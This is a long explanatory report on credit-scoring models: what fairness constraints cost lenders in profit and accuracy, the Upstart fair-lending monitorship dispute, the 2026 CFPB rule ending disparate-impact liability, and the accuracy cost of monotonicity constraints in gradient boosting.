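Changes in AUC were a poor guide to changes in profit. On average, the fairness methods lowered AUC by 4% and profit by 22%. The disparate impact remover lowered profit by 11% even though it slightly raised AUC.

Kozodoi and colleagues also pooled the results of all the methods and picked out the models that no other model beat on both profit and fairness. Among these, getting the error gap below 0.2 cost an average of 4.9% of profit compared with the most profitable model. Closing the gap completely cost more than 35%. As with the hypothetical lender, closing the last part of the gap cost much more than closing the first.

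A gap of 0.2 is still large. For example, a lender would have that gap if it refused 50% of the young applicants who would repay but only 30% of the older ones, and approved 20% of the young defaulters but 40% of the older ones. On three of the seven data sets, the average unconstrained model already had a gap below 0.2. The researchers also selected the best models after seeing the test results. A lender has to choose its model beforehand, so it would probably pay more than 4.9% for the same gap.

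The published percentages overstate the share of its actual profit that a lender would lose, because the profit formula takes the interest from good borrowers whom the lender approves and subtracts the interest it missed on good borrowers whom it refused. If 90 applicants would each repay a €1 loan with €0.27 in interest, and the lender approves 55 and refuses 35, it receives €14.85 in interest, but the formula gives only 0.27 × (55 − 35) = €5.40. Refusing one more of these applicants lowers the lender's actual income by €0.27, or 1.8%, but lowers the formula's total by €0.54, or 10%.

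The unconstrained baseline doesn't maximize profit either. Kozodoi and colleagues assume that a repaid loan returns about 27% of the sum lent and that a default loses about 27.5% on average, so a loan breaks even at a default risk of about 49%. A lender should therefore approve nearly everyone in the UK data, where 4% of applicants default. The unconstrained model approved 55%. Every debiased model also approved about 55%, though the methods changed which people got loans.

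Differences in default rates may explain why the cost varied so much between data sets. Reject option classification reduced profit by less than 5% on the three data sets with default rates under 10%, and by 20% to 48% on the other four. When almost all applicants would repay and the lender refuses nearly half of them, swapping one applicant for another usually replaces one good borrower with another. A swap is much more likely to bring in a defaulter when a third of applicants would default.

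The 4% loss for the prejudice remover is also uncertain. In the tables for individual data sets, the prejudice remover earned more than the unconstrained model on five of the seven. But the unconstrained figure is an average over four types of model, some much weaker than others, so beating it doesn't show that the fairness penalty had no effect on profit.

### Separate cut-offs for lower-income areas

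Meursault and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia changed the cut-off without changing the credit model. They used credit bureau records from 2000 to 2021 and grouped people by whether they lived in a lower-income neighbourhood, defined as one with a median income below 80% of the median for the surrounding metropolitan area. Among people who were up to date on their debts, 14% in lower-income neighbourhoods defaulted within two years, compared with 8% elsewhere.

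A logistic regression and an XGBoost model that did not use location both predicted default less well in lower-income areas. Of the people who would repay, a lender using the XGBoost model with one cut-off for everyone approved 85% in lower-income areas and 91% in other areas.

The researchers then loosened the cut-off for lower-income areas until the two rates were equal, leaving the other cut-off unchanged. A Philadelphia Fed article, *In Consumer Credit Markets, Can Fairness and Profits Rise Simultaneously*, gives the example of lowering a minimum credit score from 700 to 650. Loosening one cut-off while slightly tightening the other would have cost the lender a little less, but the lender would have refused some good borrowers in richer areas who now get loans.

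On later data not used to build the models, the looser cut-off cost the XGBoost lender about 0.6% of profit, far less than the 6.5% that equal approval of good borrowers cost in Hardt and colleagues' data. The XGBoost lender had only a modest gap to close, and about a fifth of the people lived in areas where the cut-off changed.

Switching from logistic regression to XGBoost raised profit by more than the equal-access constraint reduced it. If XGBoost without the constraint earns 1,000 units, XGBoost with equal access earns just under 995 and logistic regression earns just under 990. The constraint therefore removes more than half of the gain from switching models. In the journal version, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2025) conclude that the gains from machine learning outweigh the cost of equal access. That is true for a lender that switches only if it also accepts the constraint, but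 a lender that would have switched anyway loses the full 0.6% of profit.

The looser cut-off also raised the share of people in lower-income areas who were approved and would repay, from 58.6% to 68.2%. The share who were approved and would default rose from 2.3% to 4.1%. The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning* points out that a loan can lead to debt collection and a lower credit score for people who default.

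These shares don't fit the 0.6% profit figure. The lender gained 9.6 good loans for every 1.8 extra defaults, or 5.3 per default. If one default cancels the profit from four good loans, the change should have raised profit. Nothing changed for people in other areas, so no loss there offset the gain. Both results can be right only if they come from different samples or weightings, so the 0.6% is less certain than it looks.

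The profit measure is also only a rough stand-in for money, as Meursault and colleagues acknowledge. It counts each good loan as 1 and each default as −4, whatever the loan's size. A default here means falling at least 90 days behind on any account, because no records exist of how a loan that nobody made would have turned out. Hardt and colleagues note that an 18% risk of default on any account corresponds to a risk of only about 2% on a new loan.

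Lenders may not be allowed to use cut-offs that vary by neighbourhood. Neighbourhood often correlates with race, so US lenders generally avoid using it in credit decisions. In 2022, Meursault and colleagues left the legal question open but suggested testing the idea in special purpose credit programmes, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. Purdue University's *Making AI Credit Decisions Fairer Without Sacrificing Performance* describes a newer proposal, which sets cut-offs by how complete an applicant's credit history is instead of by geography. Its results cover predictive performance, not profit.

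### What real loans earned

The studies so far use simulated profit. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) measures the actual returns on 79,251 personal loans made in 2019 by a US online lending platform, whose software set both approvals and interest rates. For each group of borrowers, the researchers used the monthly payments to calculate the annual return on the money lent.

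Loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8% a year, compared with 7.7% for loans to Black borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3%, and loans to women 9.1%. A lender that estimates risk accurately and wants the same return from everyone should earn about the same from each group. A lower return means a group paid less interest than its risk called for, so Black borrowers and men got relatively cheap loans.

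The gaps aren't explained by the platform's aiming for higher returns on riskier loans. Black borrowers and men were among the groups with the highest target returns, and a chart in an earlier version of the study, *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, shows every group's average target between about 6.7% and 6.8%. The researchers also checked whether some groups were better at turning down expensive offers. They estimated what the loans would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first asked for, and the gaps remained.

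The more likely cause is errors in the risk estimates. The platform kept its risk scores private, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same inputs, without race or gender. It underestimated default risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women. Adding race and gender corrected both errors, although AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, well within the margin of error. A model can therefore have errors that affect what the lender earns from each group but barely change its AUC.

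Such errors change the cost of a fairness constraint. The hypothetical lender with a 20% cut-off would expect to break even on the first extra loans to a group whose predicted risk is 20%. If the group's true risk is 23%, each of those loans loses 0.15 units. If it is 18%, each earns 0.1 units, so approving more people from that group raises profit. A simulation that relies on the model's own risk estimates would calculate zero profit in both cases.

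The audit also shows that two ideas of fairness can conflict. The researchers estimate that correcting the risk estimates would raise approvals of women by 1.5 percentage points, but lower approvals of Black applicants by 3 points and raise their average interest rate by 0.8 points. A lender trying to raise its AIR for Black applicants would have to do the reverse. In any case, US law forbids lenders from using race or gender in this way.

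The audit doesn't estimate what either policy would cost in profit. It covers only loans that the platform made, so it can't show whether refused applicants would have been profitable. A group's average return is also a poor guide to the return on an additional loan to someone in that group, because the average includes many safe borrowers far from the cut-off. The researchers had to infer race and gender from names, which may have made the gaps look smaller than they are.

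### Prices, repeat business and legal risk

Kozodoi and colleagues and the Philadelphia Fed economists assume that every repaid loan earns the same amount, but real lenders can charge more for risk. If a default still loses four units, a loan with a 22.5% risk of default breaks even when repayment earns 1.16 units instead of 1. Earning 16% more per repaid loan would therefore remove the 12.5-unit loss in the example. However, higher prices might also push more borrowers into default, send the safer ones to other lenders, or replace a gap in approvals with a gap in prices. The audit covers real prices, but Coots and colleagues did not estimate how total profit would change under different ones.

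All three studies leave out later business with the same customer. Someone who repays a first loan may take out another or open a bank account. If this later business is worth 0.3 units on average, a repaid loan is worth 1.3 units in total, and the most profitable cut-off rises from 20% to 24.5%. Most of the 100 extra borrowers in the example would then be profitable.

The studies also leave out operating and borrowing costs. The hypothetical lender's 420 units of lending profit have to cover staff, offices and interest on the money it borrows. If these costs come to 300 units, a loss of 12.5 units is about 3% of lending profit but more than 10% of what remains for shareholders.

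None of the studies puts a value on legal risk, which exists with or without a fairness constraint. A lender can face a disparate impact claim over a large gap in approvals between groups, or a disparate treatment claim if it sets separate cut-offs for each group. If the hypothetical lender had a 1 in 40 chance each year of a lawsuit costing 500 units, its expected cost would be 12.5 units a year. A constraint that removed this risk without creating a new one would therefore pay for itself if it reduced annual profit by less than 12.5 units.

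## The Upstart dispute over how much accuracy a lender must give up

No US statute or regulator has set how much accuracy a lender must give up to adopt a fairer model. Upstart, an online platform that uses machine learning to approve and price consumer loans, argued over this with an outside monitor. The monitor found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants less often than white applicants, and identified a fairer version that was slightly less accurate. The monitor thought a court might well find that version good enough. Upstart wanted a stricter test of accuracy, and the monitorship ended in 2024 without an agreement.

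### How the monitorship began

Upstart launched its platform in 2014 with a model that used education as well as credit history. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, concluded that lenders such as Upstart charged people more if they had attended a historically Black or Hispanic-serving college. Upstart disputed this. In December 2020 it agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to appoint Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, as independent monitor. Upstart paid for the work, according to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?*

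Before testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admissions-test scores to grouping them by their graduates' earnings. It also adjusted the earnings figures so that minority-serving colleges as a group were equal to other colleges.

### What the monitor found

The monitor checked whether any of Upstart's inputs was a close proxy for a protected characteristic. A close proxy helps predict repayment only or mainly because it reveals a characteristic such as the applicant's race. Using one generally counts as disparate treatment. The monitor trained separate models to predict borrowers' protected characteristics from Upstart's inputs. It found no close proxies for race or national origin in 2021.

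Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), the third of the monitor's four reports, gives the results for sex and age. The monitor scored predictions by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most members of a group without wrongly including many others. The best model scored 0.75 for predicting sex, compared with 0.65 for random guessing. It scored 0.56 for predicting whether someone was 62 or older, compared with 0.06 for random guessing, so the inputs clearly revealed age.

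An input can reveal age and still predict repayment for other reasons. To check, the monitor retrained Upstart's model separately on younger and older borrowers. The inputs that revealed age still improved predictions in at least one of these models, where they could not have helped by distinguishing borrowers over 62 from younger ones. The monitor concluded that these inputs were probably not close proxies for age.

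These tests examined inputs individually, so combinations of inputs inside the model could still act as proxies. They also came after Upstart had changed how it used college data, so they don't clear the earlier model that the advocacy group criticised.

The monitor found that Black applicants had lower approval rates, with an adverse impact ratio (AIR) below 0.90, the monitor's threshold for a gap large enough to require a search for alternatives. Women also had lower approval rates, as did Hispanic applicants in the 2022 report, but their ratios were not below 0.90. The public reports omit the exact figures.

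The monitor then tried many combinations of inputs and training settings. It measured accuracy as Upstart does, with a confidential error score that covers defaults and early repayments, because a borrower who repays early pays less interest. Two of the resulting models received most of the attention.

| Change from Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
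| Loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of the lenders and investors who fund the loans | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Their annual rate of return | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

Both models narrowed the gap for Black applicants, and Model 4 raised the AIR to at least 0.90 for every group tested. The monitor considered Model 4's loss of accuracy too large but would probably have recommended Model 2. Upstart had updated its model by the time the monitor finished the analysis, so the monitor instead recommended a standard for judging future alternatives. The two sides then argued about that standard.

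A 3.6% loss of profit is six times what the Philadelphia Fed economists estimated for their equal-access rule, although that rule closed a different gap. The monitor's figure may be too high, because its calculation assumed that the existing model's predictions were exactly right, so any disagreement between the two models counted as an error by the alternative. The calculation also left out applicants whom the existing model refused but who would have repaid.

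The monitor also compared how well the models predicted default alone, and Model 2 did as well as the existing model at every level of risk. But the monitor used F1 here too, and F1 depends only on which side of a cut-off each borrower falls. If a borrower's true default risk is 10% and a model predicts 8%, the error doesn't change F1 when the cut-off is 20%, but a lender that sets its interest rate from the prediction will charge too little.

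### Two tests of "as good as the baseline"

Upstart and the monitor both measured accuracy by cross-validation. A lender splits its past borrowers into equal groups, called folds, trains the model on all but one, and tests it on the fold left out. It repeats this until it has tested on every fold. The scores vary because some folds are harder to predict than others. The table shows AUC scores, where higher is better, for a hypothetical baseline model and a fairer alternative.

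| Fold used for testing | Baseline AUC | Alternative AUC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.786 | 0.785 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.792 | 0.786 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.800 | 0.798 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.814 | 0.809 | 0.005 |
| Average | 0.800 | 0.797 | 0.003 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The standard error is roughly how far the average would typically move if the lender repeated the exercise with different borrowers. The monitor's test, here called the range test, uses the baseline's standard error. The baseline scores 0.800, give or take 0.005, so its likely range is 0.795 to 0.805. The alternative passes because its score of 0.797 is inside that range.

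Upstart's paired test compares the two models on the same folds. Both score badly on fold 1 and well on fold 5, and subtracting one score from the other on each fold removes most of that shared variation. The difference is 0.003, three times its standard error of 0.001, so the alternative almost certainly predicts slightly worse and fails the test.

At Upstart, the standard error of the error score was 10 points when the monitor used five folds. Model 2, at 4.8 points, was within that range, and Model 4, at 15.3, was outside it. Upstart's own test uses at least 15 paired differences. With 15 folds, the monitor's range would shrink to about 5 points, and Model 2 would be only just inside it.

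The range test therefore depends on how much data a lender has. A standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so with 100 times as many borrowers the hypothetical baseline's range would be only 0.0005 either way. The same alternative would then fail, although its loss of accuracy would cost the lender the same amount per loan. The paired test would also become stricter, because its standard error would fall to 0.0001 and a loss of 0.0003 would be enough to fail.

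Using the range test repeatedly could also add up to a large loss. If a lender adopts an alternative that scores 0.003 lower, treats it as the new baseline and does the same at each of the next nine updates, it could lose 0.030 in total. It can avoid this by comparing every alternative with a newly trained model that has no fairness constraint.

### The case for each test

The monitor's best argument is that a stricter test would make the search for alternatives pointless. Developers choose a baseline because it scores best on a particular measure, so a fairer model will usually score at least slightly worse on it. In its final report, also titled *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Relman Colfax warned that if lenders insist on equal scores, even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing".

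The monitor also argued that a lender accepts some uncertainty whenever it deploys a model. If Upstart accepts any performance within a certain range, it can't easily claim that another model likely to perform within that range fails to meet its needs. Federal commentary on lending law at the time supported a flexible reading, under which a practice could be illegal if the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by means with less disparate impact.

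One of the monitor's experiments suggests that small losses of accuracy may not last. The monitor trained a baseline and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the baseline's. On loans from the first three months of 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the alternative did better on two of five subsets. This evidence is weak because the experiment used a simplified version of Upstart's model and covered only one later quarter. The monitor had also used data up to early 2021 to decide which inputs to remove, so information about the test loans had influenced the alternative.

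Upstart's best argument is that uncertainty about how accurate a model will be is different from a known loss of accuracy. A shop's takings may vary by $500 from day to day, but if $50 goes missing from the till every day, the owner still loses more than $18,000 a year. Similarly, a recession might make both models less accurate than expected while the alternative remains less accurate than the baseline.

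Upstart also said that it had less room for error than a bank because it relies on outside lenders and investors for capital. It earns a fee when an applicant accepts a loan, while its partners bear most of the loss if the loan performs badly. Model 2 would therefore have raised Upstart's fee income but lowered its partners' profit. Those partners set a target return. If it were 8%, a shortfall of 0.45 percentage points would leave them with 7.55%, and they could invest elsewhere. Kareem Saleh, whose company FairPlay AI tests lending models for fairness, told American Banker that both sides were thoughtful and that the question had no obvious answer.

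Upstart usually updates its model only if the new version reduces the error by at least 1 point, because updates are costly. It evidently tolerates smaller differences, but Model 2's 4.8-point difference is well above that threshold.

The paired test is better for determining whether one model predicts worse than another. But the legal question is whether the alternative still meets the lender's need, which depends on how much accuracy is lost. The monitor acknowledged that a court could side with Upstart and might treat the estimated fall in partners' profit as evidence against Model 2.

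### How the monitorship ended

Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations. It agreed to look for alternatives whenever a group's AIR is below 0.90, and to reject any that would create a significant new gap for another group. It also developed a stronger search method based on adversarial debiasing.

Upstart planned to use this stronger method to narrow approval gaps when the AIR fell below 0.80. Between 0.80 and 0.90, it would use a more traditional search unless the model was also overestimating a group's default risk. The monitor wanted the stronger method whenever the AIR was below 0.90.

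Upstart attributed its choice to operational costs, although it had also described the method as computationally efficient. The final report gives no figure for those costs, so an outsider can't judge whether they justify the lower threshold.

In a statement that accompanied the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), Upstart said its own measures achieved the same fairness objectives as the monitor's. Nat Hoopes, Upstart's head of public policy, told American Banker that the company had found a different change that made the model fairer without reducing its accuracy. The monitor did not verify these improvements.

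Upstart also proposed a special purpose credit programme that would have offered lower interest rates to disadvantaged groups based on where they lived. The monitor and the two advocacy groups took no view on its merits and declined to collaborate on or endorse it.

### What other lenders accept

According to Relman Colfax, some lenders are more flexible than Upstart and accept an alternative model whose KS, which like AUC measures predictive performance, is up to 5% lower than the baseline's. If the baseline's KS were 0.50, the alternative's could be as low as 0.475. These lenders may take the limit from their rules for rebuilding ageing models.

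In 35 interviews by Black and colleagues, a few participants described searches that allow a 1–2% loss of performance, while a former regulator recalled several companies that would accept no loss. The table applies these standards and the two from the Upstart dispute to the hypothetical baseline with an AUC of 0.800.

| Standard | Lowest acceptable AUC | Alternative at 0.797 |
|---|---|---|
| No measured loss | 0.800 | Rejected |
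| Paired test, accepting a loss of up to two standard errors | 0.798 | Rejected |
| Range test | 0.795 | Accepted |
| Loss of up to 1% | 0.792 | Accepted |
| Loss of up to 2% | 0.784 | Accepted |

Even a 2% tolerance for lost accuracy would rule out some of the fairest models in the FinRegLab tests. The largest gains in AIR there lowered an AUC of 0.871 by about 0.025, or 2.9%, while a 2% tolerance would allow a drop of only about 0.017.

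The same percentage tolerance also allows a larger loss on some measures than on others. Random guessing has a KS of 0 but an AUC of 0.5. A lender that allowed a 5% fall from an AUC of 0.800 would accept 0.760 and lose 13% of the model's advantage over guessing. A 5% fall in KS would lose only 5%. The interviewees' 1–2% is therefore hard to compare with the monitor's 5% unless both use the same measure.

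### Business pressure and supervision

According to the interviews, business executives usually had the final say on whether to adopt a fairer model. One engineer said an executive could decide the alternative was "not worth the cost" and accept the legal risk of keeping the original model. A lawyer at another institution said, "I don't think we have to make unprofitable decisions." Participants also described arguments between staff responsible for predictive performance and staff responsible for fairness.

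How lenders organise the work can make a good alternative harder to find. Some lenders withhold both demographic data and the results of fairness tests from modellers. One engineer described colleagues who learned that they had to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Another lender gave modellers a tool that estimates bias but limited how often they could run it, fearing that repeated use would amount to building the model with race in mind.

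Participants said that supervision was the main reason they did the work. Federal examiners inspect lenders routinely, without waiting for a complaint, and can order changes. A lawyer said the institution searched for alternatives more to avoid "an unpleasant fair lending exam" than out of worry about lawsuits. A participant who knew the insurance industry, where no such requirement applied, had not seen regular testing there.

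However, examinations don't guarantee fairer models. Several lenders concentrated on documents that justified an existing gap, such as a memo explaining why they had rejected every alternative. One engineer said many institutions wanted "a credible performance" of a search to satisfy the regulator. One lender often didn't test conventional credit models, partly because its staff weren't sure what they would change.

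These accounts may not be typical. Although the researchers approached more than 100 people, they interviewed no one from smaller lenders or state regulators. Participants may also have described their employers' practices too favourably. But fair lending examinations are confidential, so outsiders have few other ways to learn what lenders do.

### The 2026 change to federal rules

Black and colleagues held their interviews before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) changed its position on disparate impact. The bureau published its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), on 22 April. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had indicated since 1977 that lenders could be liable for the effects of a neutral policy. The new rule provides that the act "does not authorize disparate-impact liability". It took effect on 21 July, according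 to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the credit act, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and some employment laws, but the bureau argues that those laws contain language about effects that the credit act lacks. The earlier regulation relied instead on the act's legislative history, including a 1976 Senate report stating that courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices.

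The bureau also gave two policy reasons. It was concerned that lenders might take race or sex into account to reduce their liability, which would defeat the act's purpose. It also feared that uncertainty about the effects on protected groups might deter lenders from adopting new or cheaper methods. These concerns resemble the costs Upstart described, but the bureau does not estimate their size in the part of the rule that explains them.

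The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, and most opposed the change. Opponents argued that disparate impact claims matter more as lenders adopt AI, because a complex model can produce a large gap without anyone intending it. Many industry groups supported the rule. One told the bureau that lenders already have every incentive to lend to all creditworthy borrowers and to find policies that needlessly prevent it. In the interviews, however, several participants said that their firms did such work only because of regulation.

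The rule removes the commentary that the monitor had cited to support its flexible standard. It also adds restrictions on special purpose credit programmes, which Upstart had proposed as another way to help disadvantaged borrowers.

Other federal agencies have also pulled back from enforcing disparate impact. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing such claims. According to Black and colleagues, a CFPB memo had in effect ended the agency's disparate impact reviews even before the new rule, by ruling out bias assessments based solely on statistical evidence.

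### How lenders have responded

Little public evidence exists of what lenders have done since the rule took effect. No published survey appears to show how many have stopped searching for fairer models or tightened their limits on lost accuracy. Statements from before then suggest that some will do less. A lawyer told Black and colleagues that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". Another pointed out that testing without a legal requirement can create legal risk, presumably because it leaves a record of gaps that the lender did not fix. Some commenters on the proposed rule asked the CFPB to clarify whether lenders could still lawfully use statistical techniques such as proxy analysis to check their compliance.

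Lower legal risk also reduces what a lender can justify spending on fairness. The hypothetical lender with 420 units of profit faced a 1 in 40 chance of a lawsuit each year, at an expected cost of 12.5 units. If the new rule cut that chance to 1 in 200, the expected cost would fall to 2.5 units. A fairer model that removed the risk but reduced profit by 5 units would have paid for itself before the change but not after it.

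Lenders have reasons to keep testing. The Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages, and California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have their own strict anti-discrimination rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. The courts could also overturn the federal rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association challenged it in federal court on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

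## Requiring credit risk to rise and fall in the expected direction

Lenders also have to justify how a model treats each piece of information about an applicant. A monotonicity constraint, such as a rule that more missed payments never lower the predicted risk, makes this easier and usually reduces accuracy only slightly. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured losses from about zero to 2.9% of AUC on five public data sets, with losses of 0.2% or less on the two largest.

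### Why a model may reward a missed payment

A flexible model follows its training data closely, even where it has few borrowers to learn from. In *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, Wang and Gupta (2020) used the records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan to train a model on marital status and the number of months a customer was behind on payments. The model predicted a lower default risk for customers five or six months behind than for those two or three months behind. Only 122 of about 21,000 training customers were at least three months behind. That leaves roughly 20 for each further month of delay, and the default rate among 20 people can easily be off by 10 percentage points by chance.

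Such a dip can also be real. Suppose a bank offers a repayment plan to anyone who misses three payments. Customers on the plan might then default less often than customers who have missed only two.

The dip is a problem for the staff who validate the bank's models, whether it is real or caused by chance. A chance dip won't recur among the next applicants, and a real one needs an explanation that the model doesn't supply.

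A lender that tells an applicant it refused them because they missed two payments would struggle to explain why it would have approved them if they had missed three. Wang and Gupta point out that many people would find it unfair to get a worse score for paying a bill sooner.

A monotonicity constraint rules this out. If z is the number of missed payments and x stands for all the other inputs, the predicted risk f must satisfy

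f(x, z + 1) ≥ f(x, z)

for every possible x and z. For an input such as income, the inequality points the other way. The rule compares applicants who are identical in every other respect, so someone with three missed payments can still get a lower predicted risk than someone with two if, say, she earns more.

### How gradient boosting enforces the constraint

Gradient boosting builds each tree one split at a time, with each split dividing borrowers into two groups. For every possible split, the algorithm calculates the value it would assign to each group and how much the split would reduce the prediction error. It normally picks the split with the largest reduction.

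With a constraint on missed payments, the algorithm also checks that predicted risk does not fall as missed payments increase. Suppose a split would assign a risk of 45% to borrowers with at most two missed payments and 40% to those with more. The algorithm rejects that split, however much it would reduce the error. The two groups keep the same value unless another split separates them.

This check isn't enough, because a later split could reverse the order. Suppose a tree assigns a 30% risk to borrowers with few missed payments and 60% to those with many. A later split on debt might then raise some of the first group above 60%. The simplest way to prevent this is to use the midpoint, 45%, as the maximum for all later values on the "few" side and the minimum for those on the "many" side.

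Every tree keeps the right order, so their sum does too, and converting the total score into a probability doesn't change the order. The guarantee therefore holds for any applicant, including kinds absent from the training data, whereas a fairness constraint comes with no such guarantee.

The midpoint limit is often stricter than necessary. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) gives an example that carries over to lending. Suppose the tree next splits the borrowers with many missed payments by debt, and predicts a default rate of 50% for those with low debt and 80% for those with high debt. Suppose also that the true default rate is 70% among borrowers with few missed payments and high debt. The tree could predict 70% for this group and risk would still rise with missed payments, because borrowers with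 high debt and many missed payments are at 80%. But the midpoint rule caps the group's prediction at 45%.

LightGBM, a popular gradient boosting library, uses the midpoint rule by default, although its developers acknowledge that the rule "over-constrains the predictions". Its "intermediate" setting would raise the cap in the example to 50%, and its slower "advanced" setting would allow the full 70%. The gain in practice may be small. When Auguste and colleagues tested their best method on census data, it reduced the prediction error by up to 1% early in training but by only about 0.1% once the model was at its best. Later trees probably correct much of the distortion in earlier ones.

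*Monotonic Constraints*, a page of XGBoost's documentation, describes another side effect. To save time, the software considers only a limited number of cut-offs for each input. If the constraint rules out all of them, the tree stops growing too early. Developers can avoid this by allowing more cut-offs. Some of the performance loss measured under a monotonicity constraint may therefore come from software settings rather than the requirement itself.

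### The loss of accuracy on five data sets

Koklev tested the libraries XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. For each library and data set, the benchmark compares a constrained model with an unconstrained one trained on the same borrowers and inputs. Koklev chose the best settings for each model separately from the same set of up to 625 combinations, so the unconstrained model is a fair baseline.

Koklev used a paired bootstrap to check whether a difference could be due to chance. This method draws 1,000 random samples from the test borrowers, in which some people appear several times and others not at all. It scores both models on each sample and records the difference. The middle 95% of those differences forms a confidence interval.

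The table shows the range across the three libraries. Give Me Some Credit is a dataset of consumer borrowers from an online modelling competition, and Lending Club is a US peer-to-peer lender. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so a higher score means worse predictions. For a borrower with a predicted default risk of 10%, the squared difference is 0.01 if they repay and 0.81 if they default.

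| Data set | Loans or firms | Constrained inputs | Loss of AUC | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German consumer loans | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | −0.5% to 1.1% | −0.7% to 1.9% |
| Polish companies | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.0% to 2.9% | 12.7% to 13.0% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.3% to 0.8% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.5% |
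| Lending Club | 1,054,624 | 3 of 8 | 0.0% to 0.1% | −0.2% to 0.1% |

These percentages are shares of the baseline's whole AUC. For a model with an AUC of 0.80, a 2.9% loss is 0.023, or about 8% of its advantage over guessing. A 0.1% loss is 0.0008, or about 0.3% of that advantage. The debiasing methods in the FinRegLab tests also lowered AUC by about 2.9% when they raised the adverse impact ratio by 0.10. On the two largest data sets, the monotonicity constraints lowered AUC by less than a tenth as much.

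The AUC loss was statistically clear in 10 of the 15 comparisons, but in none of the German ones. The German test set has only 300 borrowers, and the interval for XGBoost, −1.0% to 3.2%, is compatible with both no loss and a loss as large as the Polish one. Koklev also divided each data set into training and test borrowers only once, so the intervals don't measure how much the results would vary with different training data.

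On the Polish bankruptcy data, the Brier score worsened by 13% while AUC fell by only 2% to 3%. Koklev treats the Brier score as a measure of calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual default rates), but it also worsens when a model gets worse at separating risky firms from safe ones. Poorer separation may be the main problem here, because a measure of how many of the firms flagged as risky really go bankrupt fell by 14% to 16%. AUC can fall only slightly despite such mistakes because it counts every pair of a bankrupt and a surviving firm equally, and most of those pairs are easy to rank.

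Wang and Gupta also measured a loss on the Taiwanese data, using a simpler kind of model with 24 inputs and six constraints. Accuracy on new customers fell from 82.0% to 80.9%. They attribute the fall to chance, since accuracy on the training data hardly changed. If the fall is real, the constrained model lost more than a quarter of the original model's advantage over predicting that nobody defaults, which would be right for 78% of customers.

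### Constraints that point the wrong way

Koklev also trained XGBoost models with every constraint reversed, so that predicted risk could only fall as missed payments rose.

| Data set | AUC loss, expected direction | AUC loss, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Polish companies | 2.3% | about 3.7% |
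| German consumer loans | 1.1% | 2.5% |

A reversed constraint rejects most of the useful splits on an input, so it has much the same effect as deleting the input. The large losses on the first three data sets show that the models relied heavily on the constrained inputs and that most of the expected directions were right.

The test reversed all the constraints at once, so it can't show that each one was right. One of the nine Taiwanese constraints requires predicted risk to rise with the customer's credit limit. Banks tend to give higher limits to customers they consider safe, and in this data set a higher limit goes with a lower risk of default, so this constraint may cause some of the Taiwanese loss.

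On the Polish data, the constraints in the expected direction reduced performance by more than half as much as the reversed ones did. Koklev suggests that constraints inherently reduce performance on this data set. Another possibility is that some of the expected directions are wrong for some firms. For example, one constraint requires risk to rise with the ratio of long-term debt to equity. A firm with long-term debt of 50 and equity of 100 has a ratio of 0.5. If losses push another firm's equity down to −10, the same debt gives it a ratio of −5. If their other inputs are equal, the constrained model must rate the second firm as no riskier than the first, even though the second firm owes more than it owns.

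### Why more data usually makes the constraint cheaper

Suppose 40% of borrowers with two missed payments default, and 45% of those with three. If a lender has records of 20 borrowers in each group, the observed default rates will be in the wrong order nearly a third of the time. With 2,000 in each group, that happens in fewer than one in 1,000 samples. A model trained on the larger sample almost always learns the right direction without the constraint, so adding it changes very little.

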